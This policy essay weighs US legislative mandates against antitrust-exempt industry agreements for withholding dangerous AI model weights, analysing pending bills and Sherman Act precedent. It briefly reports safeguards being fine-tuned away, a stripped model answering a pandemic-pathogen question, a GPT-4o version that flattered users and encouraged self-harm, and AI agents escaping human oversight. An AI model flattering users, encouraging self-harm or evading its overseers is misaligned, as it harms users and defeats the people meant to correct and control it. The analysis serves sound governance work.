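# Government mandates and antitrust-exempt industry agreements as ways to limit the release of AI model weights

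## Why withholding weights takes either a law or an agreement

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. As models gain abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, US policymakers are weighing two ways to prevent the release of the most dangerous models' weights. The government can forbid or restrict publication by law, or it can exempt developers from antitrust law so that they can agree to withhold weights. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing on what they will not supply. In 2026, Congress had before it both proposed mandates and the Schiff–Banks bill, which would create an antitrust exemption.

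### What a release gives away

When a developer sells access to a model, the model stays on the developer's computers. Customers send it requests, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A filter screens each request before the model answers, and another may screen the answer. The developer can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, close accounts, or quickly replace the model with a safer one.

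Publishing the weights ends that control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer loses. The filters are separate programs, so anyone running the model on their own machine can leave them off. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples of their own choosing (fine-tuning), and enough fine-tuning removes any model's safeguards. Designers of tamper-resistant models can only hope to make this burdensome. Thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

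A developer also cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face when the paper appeared. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

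A government can still restrict access to a model after its weights are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that ordinary users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off such services makes a model much less accessible, but add that no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Those copies matter most if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from a few determined people.

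Of the ways to make weights safer to publish, the one with the best results so far is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report experiments in which this sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and one such filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. But another team found its own filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and it is still unclear whether filtering can remove skill at attacking computers without also removing skill at defending them.

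So for some models the only choice may be between publishing the weights and withholding them. Proposals to withhold usually depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which the weights stay private. The industry has not agreed on a threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Time is also short. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, and the developers of those closed models have reported that their models are nearing critical risk levels.

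Open weights also have benefits. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier system whose internals they could not otherwise have examined.

### Why each developer may release anyway

Suppose two developers, A and B, have models with the same dangerous ability, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. If only one publishes, it takes users from its rival, which raises its own payoff by 3 and lowers the rival's by 3. If both publish, these gains and losses cancel out. Publishing also harms both developers through incidents, lost public trust and hasty regulation. The first release lowers each developer's payoff by 2. The second lowers it by only 1 more, because most of the harm was already possible. These numbers are illustrative.

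| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A releases** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B withholds, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If B releases, A gets −3 by releasing and −5 by withholding. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. B's payoffs are the same, so both release and get −3 each, when both would have gotten 0 by withholding.

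More generally, let *g* be what a developer takes from its rival by releasing alone, *h₁* the damage to each developer from one release, and *h₂* the damage to each from two releases. If *g* is larger than both *h₁* and *h₂ − h₁*, each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both would still prefer that neither released, as long as *h₂* is above zero.

If releasing carries a penalty *p*, any penalty above 2 in the table makes withholding the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, withholding is better only if the rival also withholds, so each developer's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. Trust matters more here than in most bargains between firms because a release cannot be undone, even if the rival retaliates by releasing too.

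If the damage falls entirely on third parties, *h₁* and *h₂* are zero for the developers, and they face no dilemma. Mutual release then leaves them no worse off than mutual restraint, so they have no reason to want an agreement, and only a rule from outside would change what they do.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the reasoning behind this table to a joint pause in AI development, borrowing it from a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and others, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. He points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is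 what a developer facing this table would offer. Both examples concern development, where a pause means giving up far more revenue than withholding weights does.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example more closely related to model weights. After one developer published a model relying on its internal safety framework, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. This fits the pattern expected from the table, but it is weak evidence because the two companies may have judged their models safe or planned the releases long before.

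### The two instruments

A mandate is a binding government rule or order that forbids the release of weights or sets conditions on it, whether or not developers consent. In the table, the government itself sets *p*, as a fine or some other sanction.

An antitrust exemption is a statutory provision that shields specified conduct from antitrust liability. It removes a legal obstacle to an agreement to withhold weights, but it doesn't require developers to sign one. If they do sign, the result is an immunized agreement, in which the developers write *p* into their contract. *p* then binds only the signatories, and other developers remain as free to publish their weights as before.

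A reader might wonder why developers need permission to promise each other that they will be careful.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, declares illegal "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, but courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw most commerce, as the U.S. Supreme Court recognized in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Courts use two main tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering the parties' aims. Under the rule of reason, it examines the particular business and weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

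The Court held in *Professional Engineers* that the "rule of reason" considers only an agreement's effect on competition. The name is misleading because it suggests that courts will hear any sensible argument. An agreement that prevented a great many deaths but did nothing for competition would have no valid defense under this test.

Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association had capped the number of its member colleges' football games on television and let no college appear more than six times in two years. The trial court found that many more games would have aired without the cap, and that the networks paid more because of it. The Supreme Court described the plan as an agreement among competitors to fix prices and limit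 output, which it would ordinarily condemn per se. It applied the rule of reason instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. The plan still failed, because the association had to prove a justification based on competition, as an affirmative defense, and could not. The Court added that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

AI developers would find it hard to avoid the per se rule the way the colleges did. A football league needs joint rules before there is anything to broadcast, while a developer can build and publish a model on its own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists courts' inexperience with an arrangement as another possible ground for avoiding the rule and cites the *NCAA* decision. The opinion gives that reading little support. The Court expressly said that its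 decision not to apply the per se rule did not rest on inexperience, and it explained in a footnote that agreements to limit output are generally suspect enough to condemn without studying the industry.

In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the kind of safety defense that AI companies would need for an agreement to withhold weights. An engineering society's code of ethics barred its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, shoddy work and make bridges and buildings unsafe. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. The defense amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts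 can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would effectively repeal the statute, and it said that an industry seeking one should ask Congress.

Better evidence of danger would therefore not necessarily help developers in court, since doubt about the facts was not why the judges ruled against the engineers.

The law leaves some room for safety agreements among competitors, but no general counsel would want to rely on it. In a footnote to the same opinion, the Court accepts that courts have upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, provided that they have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or the seller. Justice Blackmun, concurring, would have left open whether benefits other than more competition might count in favor of professional rules. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers,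 because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. That differs from a client getting a bad bridge cheaply, but perhaps less than it seems, because the Court's list of dangerous products expressly included those that harm "the public at large."

Misjudging antitrust law can be expensive, because a successful private plaintiff can recover treble damages, or three times its actual loss. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private parties bring most antitrust suits. Felstead notes that federal decisions about whom to pursue do not bind the states. A favorable signal from federal officials therefore leaves much of the legal risk in place.

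The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens these rules for joint research. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the act guarantees that qualifying ventures are judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not help companies that agree to withhold weights.

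### Deciding alone, promising together, obeying a law

A developer that decides by itself to keep its weights private does not violate Section 1, which covers only agreements. The U.S. Supreme Court said this in *Professional Engineers* about a single engineer who declines to quote a price. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), it repeated that there is no liability under Section 1 without an agreement, even if one firm's conduct has the same economic effect as a conspiracy would. Several developers may each decide to withhold, and know that the others are doing so, without breaking the law. But a developer that withholds in this way cannot rely on a promise from its rival, and the payoff table shows what it could lose without one.

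Felstead's 2025 paper analyzes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and all of them pause when one model fails. If each developer pauses voluntarily, the antitrust risk is small. If they sign a contract to pause, a court may well treat it as a bare limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared outside auditor give the developers a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's product. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a joint promise believable are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

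An agreement to withhold weights is narrower than a pause, since the signatories could go on selling access to the same models. They would surely stress this in court. A plaintiff would draw the opposite conclusion: the agreement removes the free version and leaves the paid one. Imagine a company that pays $1 million a year for access and could have run the published weights itself for $400,000. It would claim a loss of $600,000 a year, and $1.8 million after trebling. (These figures, too, are only illustrative.)

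It probably doesn't matter much that the weights would have been free. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to their patients' insurers, who wanted them to check whether the proposed treatment was necessary. The Court declined to use the per se rule but still found the case easy under the rule of reason, because competitors had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted. The Federal Trade Commission did not have to show that anyone had paid more. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and patients would suffer, but the Court rejected this argument, relying on *Professional Engineers*. It also held that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because the practice is unlawful, so developers could not defend a private pact by showing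 that publication already broke some other rule.

The analogy is imperfect because the dentists were serving paying patients, while a person who downloads weights may have no other dealings with the developer. A court could therefore find the effect on trade harder to trace. But published weights compete with paid access, which many of the likely signatories sell.

*Fisher* shows why obeying a law is different. Voters in Berkeley, California, had capped rents on about 23,000 homes, and landlords sued, arguing that the cap was price fixing. The Court agreed that the landlords would have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to set the same rents, even out of kindness to their tenants. The city's cap was lawful because the government had imposed it. People who comply with the same rule have not conspired with one another, whatever the rule's economic effect. The same reasoning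 applies to a developer that withholds its weights because a statute requires it.

The Court also warned about hybrid schemes, in which the law merely enforces private firms' decisions. It had struck down a California system in which wine producers set prices and the state required wholesalers to charge them. A state law that let developers choose the capability threshold and then enforced their choice on everyone could face the same objection. Congress has more freedom because it can change the Sherman Act itself.

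Congress has granted antitrust exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers, among others. In 1953 a federal court held that the teams of the National Football League had broken the law by agreeing to keep certain games off the air in one another's cities. Congress, aware of that ruling, later gave professional leagues an exemption to sell their broadcasting rights jointly. Colleges had no such exemption when their own football television plan reached the Supreme Court.

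## The case for a government mandate

Supporters of a mandate worry that a developer could refuse to sign an agreement to withhold weights, because a single release can give everyone a capability that all the other developers have withheld. Senator Adam Schiff of California makes this argument about a related safeguard, independent monitors inside AI companies. He welcomes the largest companies' calls for regulation but writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require monitors at every company. Schiff also co-sponsors the antitrust exemption, so at least one of its backers does not treat it as a substitute for a mandate.

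A hypothetical example shows how much risk can come from developers who refuse to sign an agreement. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If eight of them sign an agreement and never break it, the other two still leave a 19% chance. A law that cut every developer's chance to 1% would reduce the overall chance to just under 10%. But if those two were abroad and beyond the law's reach, the overall chance would be about 25%, higher than under the agreement. The argument for a mandate therefore depends on the law covering more developers than an agreement would.

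A government can also punish violations more heavily than the parties to an industry agreement can. A company that breaks a contract ordinarily owes the other parties compensation for their own losses, and American courts tend not to enforce contractual penalties far above that. This compensation would not ordinarily cover the people a dangerous release might kill, because they are not parties to the contract. A statute can set fines according to the danger and make violations punishable by prison. It can also restrain developers who would suffer none of the harm themselves.

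Supporters of a mandate also want officials who answer to voters to choose the capability threshold, because that choice determines how much risk strangers must bear in return for the benefits of open models. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs of California when she and two colleagues announced their own bill.

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals made this case to the leaders of the Senate in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free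 to go further. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. As evidence, they cited a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and whistleblowers' accounts of what companies had not disclosed.

The letter is evidence of broad support for public standards, but it never mentions model weights, and the secrecy its signatories complained of concerns models that companies had not released at all. The signatories did not address whether those standards should forbid publication. Their objection to companies writing their own rules does apply directly to an antitrust-exempt agreement, because the companies that sign one might choose the threshold themselves.

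Supporters also want Congress to act before a disaster. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who has a bill with Senators Mark Warner and Andy Kim, argued in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) that Congress needs to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. Acting early is especially important for model weights, because a law passed after publication cannot recall the copies.

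### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a mandate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a draft they released in June. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since published a revised version. As of December 4, she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers. The figures and procedures below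 come from the July bill.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a separate bill. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text. Hashim and colleagues did not include the senators' bill in their December count of serious bills on advanced AI.

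Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared at about the same time as the draft. All of these proposals would give the government some power to stop a release, but they differ in how a release becomes subject to that power.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate proposals (September) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
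|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier models |
| **Standard** | The developer's own framework, within federal minimum requirements | A duty to design against catastrophic risk | Safety standards that the government sets |
| **Who tests** | The developer, with private verifiers checking the largest companies | Still in dispute in September | Government evaluators inside the companies |
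| **Power to stop a release** | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Government may block models it judges unsafe | Commerce Secretary may block unacceptably dangerous models |
| **Challenge** | Hearing, then federal court | Federal court | Sponsors promise due process |

### Who must comply, and how dangerous is too dangerous

A mandate first has to define whom it binds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in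 revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in this group.

The sponsors say these thresholds spare small companies. Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the link to research and development spending as a way to let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. But sparing small companies is a problem for a mandate on weights, because a small company's published model can do as much damage as a large company's. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would also escape the bill altogether, however dangerous it was. Under the bill, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must take advances in efficiency into account and can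 raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Those advances are a reason to lower it, because they let developers get the same ability from less computation.

The Senate negotiators chose capability, at least in outline, as the test for which models their bill would cover. Stan reports that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. The bill's effect on open-weight models would depend on whether "most advanced" means a fixed level of ability or a position relative to the best current model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a relative test might never cover them, even after they passed the level of ability that had worried Congress.

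After coverage comes the threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- helped with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways that are not publicly available;
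- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The phrase about public availability could matter a great deal to a developer that publishes second. If one open-weight model already explains how to make a certain virus, the next developer could argue that its own model offers nothing that isn't already public. But another clause excuses information only if people can find it in a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data), which suggests that one dangerous release does not excuse the next. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses, and its ruling would decide whether the law still restrained anyone after the first release.

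### Testing the model that people will actually use

The FRONTIER Act leaves most testing to the developer. A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to deploy. The Under Secretary writes minimum requirements for these frameworks. Each company must follow its own framework, and an auditor checks every year whether it has. Only very large developers face an outside judgment on whether the framework is good enough. Their verifiers must report at least every six months on whether each company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

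The coalition asked for something stronger, because it wanted the government to set the standards. Hashim and colleagues describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the December bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would come much closer to the coalition's demand. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally, and would require models to meet government standards. In the Senate talks, Klobuchar similarly insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

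The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece on the June draft, argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional, but that licensed private organizations should do the work because suitable tests do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose evaluations and audits depend on methods that nobody has developed. Congress can require companies to pass tests before anyone has written them, but the requirement will have little effect until the tests exist.

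A common objection to federal review of open models, which Tech Policy Press describes, is that evaluators would test a model with its safeguards in place, while criminals would use a copy without them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in a laboratory and start a pandemic, and it answered. This is a good objection to testing only the version the developer releases, but evaluators could remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require this, though the Under Secretary could include it in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

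### The order, the penalty and the appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may stop a release by suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. Because this definition requires only the risk to be imminent, the Secretary could reasonably find that publishing a model would create such a risk at once, even if an attacker needed a year to build a weapon with it. The Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits to make this finding, although the verifiers must weigh them in their own assessments.

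The Secretary can act quickly by issuing a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. After receiving the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order can replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew the final order as often as necessary but must make a new finding each time.

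Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day. Anyone who does so willfully can also face a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison. Ordinary breaches, such as failing to publish a report, cost up to $1 million a day.

State attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports and audits can sue over them. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), which accompanied the June draft, says enforcement is shared so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure." However, only the federal attorney general can enforce emergency orders. An administration that chose not to issue or enforce an order could leave dangerous weights free to circulate.

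Under the July bill, a federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but no court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. Filing a case does not suspend the order. Under the June draft, as the Washington Examiner described it, a state or federal attorney general would have asked a court to block deployment after a verifier found a model too dangerous. Letting the Secretary act before a judge reviews the decision makes sense when the harm cannot be undone, but it puts a great deal of trust in one official.

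The Senate negotiators also proposed letting companies challenge a block in federal court, and in September they were still debating how much power the government should have. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

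The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment plainly covers the release of weights. To deploy a model means to make it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software," apart from access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification," which is a significant change in how a company deploys a model. Such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that already sells access to a model must report on it again if it decides to publish the weights.

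The July bill does not require a developer to wait between reporting and release. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer could post its risk assessment and release the weights five minutes later without asking anyone's permission. In the earlier payoff table, *p*, the penalty for releasing, stays at zero until the Secretary issues an order, as long as the developer has done its paperwork and followed its own framework. A short mandatory delay between the report and the release would close this gap.

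The Senate proposals concern the "release" of models, a word that would ordinarily include publishing weights. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company that sells access to a model can take many of those steps after launch, but one that publishes the weights has to take almost all of them beforehand. The requirement could therefore be much harder to meet with open weights, even if the law didn't treat them differently.

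A House bill about shutdowns might restrict the release of weights even more, though it does not mention publication. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a proposal to require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. If the duty covers copies that other people have downloaded, publishing the weights of a covered model would be unlawful. If it covers only the systems a developer runs, open-weight developers could comply easily and the danger from downloaded copies would remain.

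The SAFE AI Act calls for testing before what Hashim and colleagues call "internal or external deployment," which on any ordinary reading includes publishing weights. Two relevant objections to the bill are that it would make developers get permission to publish and that it would make them liable for versions that other people fine-tune later.

The objection about permission applies more to Schiff's MONITOR Act than to the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act lets the Commerce Secretary block a release. If the government does nothing, a developer can release its model under a power to block but not under a licensing regime. However, the SAFE AI Act also requires models to meet government standards, and government evaluators test them before deployment.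 If a developer cannot release a model until the evaluators have finished, it needs their cooperation, which in practice is close to needing permission.

Licensing has had support within the AI industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before federal policymakers turned against regulating them.

The liability objection is harder to settle. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A stranger might download a model, train away its refusals and set it to attack a hospital's computers. Only the stranger intended the attack, so the developer's liability would depend on whose intention counts and on whether the altered copy is still the developer's model. A rule that held developers responsible for every altered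 copy would be close to a ban on publishing capable models, because no developer could control the risk or easily insure against it. A narrower rule might cover only what the original model does by itself, which would still let most open-weight developers publish.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also covers fine-tuned versions of the model it names, unless the order provides otherwise. But the bill does not make the original developer pay for harm that a third party causes with a fine-tuned version.

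### One model under two bills

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years it has earned $300 million and spent $2 billion on AI development. It sells access to the model and now wants to publish the weights. In testing, its staff find that the model gives real help in making a dangerous virus once someone removes its safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the mildest of the December bills, this company counts as a large developer but not a very large one. It must have a published framework, a yearly audit and a current registration, but no licensed verifier assesses whether the framework is adequate. If the framework rules out publishing a model this dangerous, the company would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for publishing it anyway. It can avoid them by changing the framework. It then has 30 days to publish its reasons, so it could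 release the weights before explaining the change. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might prevent such a change, depending on how strict they were.

Now suppose an employee warns the Commerce Department before the release, and the Secretary issues a provisional order that day. The company requests a hearing on day 10 and loses on day 40. The Secretary has until day 45 to issue a final order, which would keep the weights private until about day 135 and could then be renewed. If the company ignored the order and left the weights online for 30 days, its fines could reach $300 million, equal to all of its revenue from the past three years.

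If the warning came a day after publication, the order would achieve much less. It would bind the company and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with the company, perhaps including a platform that hosted the weights on its behalf. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was working alone.

Under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strictest of the bills, government evaluators would test the model much earlier, before the company's own staff could use it. If they tested it with the safeguards removed, they would discover the virus problem before anyone had set a release date. The model would have to meet the government's standard, and the Secretary could block publication. The company might still be able to sell access with filters in place if the standard distinguished between a model kept on the company's servers and one released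 for others to run.

All of this assumes the law is fully in force. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, government testing would begin around July 2028. By then, if open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones by no more than a year, developers could have published weights that matched the best closed models of summer 2027. The Secretary would have emergency powers almost from the start, so for the first 18 months the imagined company would face much the same law under the strictest bill as under the mildest.

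## The case for exempting an industry agreement from antitrust law

If antitrust law let developers agree to withhold dangerous weights, they could do so during those 18 months without waiting for officials to act. Supporters of an exemption argue that developers learn of a danger before anyone else, that some of them want to withhold weights, and that legal uncertainty deters them from doing so jointly.

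### What developers know and what they have offered

A developer can test its model long before outsiders get to use it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a company's researchers may find a danger that also affects other companies' models, and that the companies need to be able to respond together before hostile actors exploit it. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models, to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

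One developer's caution achieves little if rivals with comparable models are less cautious. Just Security gives the example of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from another company's model. If three American companies have equally capable models and two of them restrict access, a Chinese laboratory can distill the third company's model. The argument is even stronger for weights, because a developer that publishes them gives away the whole model and not only its answers.

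The UK's AI Security Institute estimates, according to Just Security, that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. An agreement that delayed the release of weights by another six months would more than double a four-month gap.

In a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, the Anthropic Institute made one of the clearest offers to hold back. As Felstead recounts, the essay concedes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. A company that stopped alone would only change which company led, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic therefore wants several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same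 conditions and verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that keeping this promise could violate Section 1, because the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two would then have agreed that OpenAI should stop competing.

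AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

These offers are weak evidence of what the companies would sign, since a company commits itself to little by making an offer while nobody can safely accept it. The offers also concern the development of models rather than the release of weights. A company that already keeps its weights private gives up almost nothing by promising to continue, so an agreement on release would change the most if developers that now publish their weights signed it.

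### How much the law deters them

The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had forced members to be conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security also cites the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted in 2024 that cautious company lawyers would allow little cooperation between ordinary employees without official guidance or a safe harbor. Late that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

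In a smaller example from Felstead, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025. They tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

Agency guidance would help, and the two agencies have opened an inquiry into writing new guidelines. A company can already ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, so supporters want a statute.

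Supporters of an exemption have a precedent in cybersecurity. Companies once hesitated to warn each other about hackers because their lawyers had told them that sharing information with competitors was risky. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts this kind of sharing from antitrust law.

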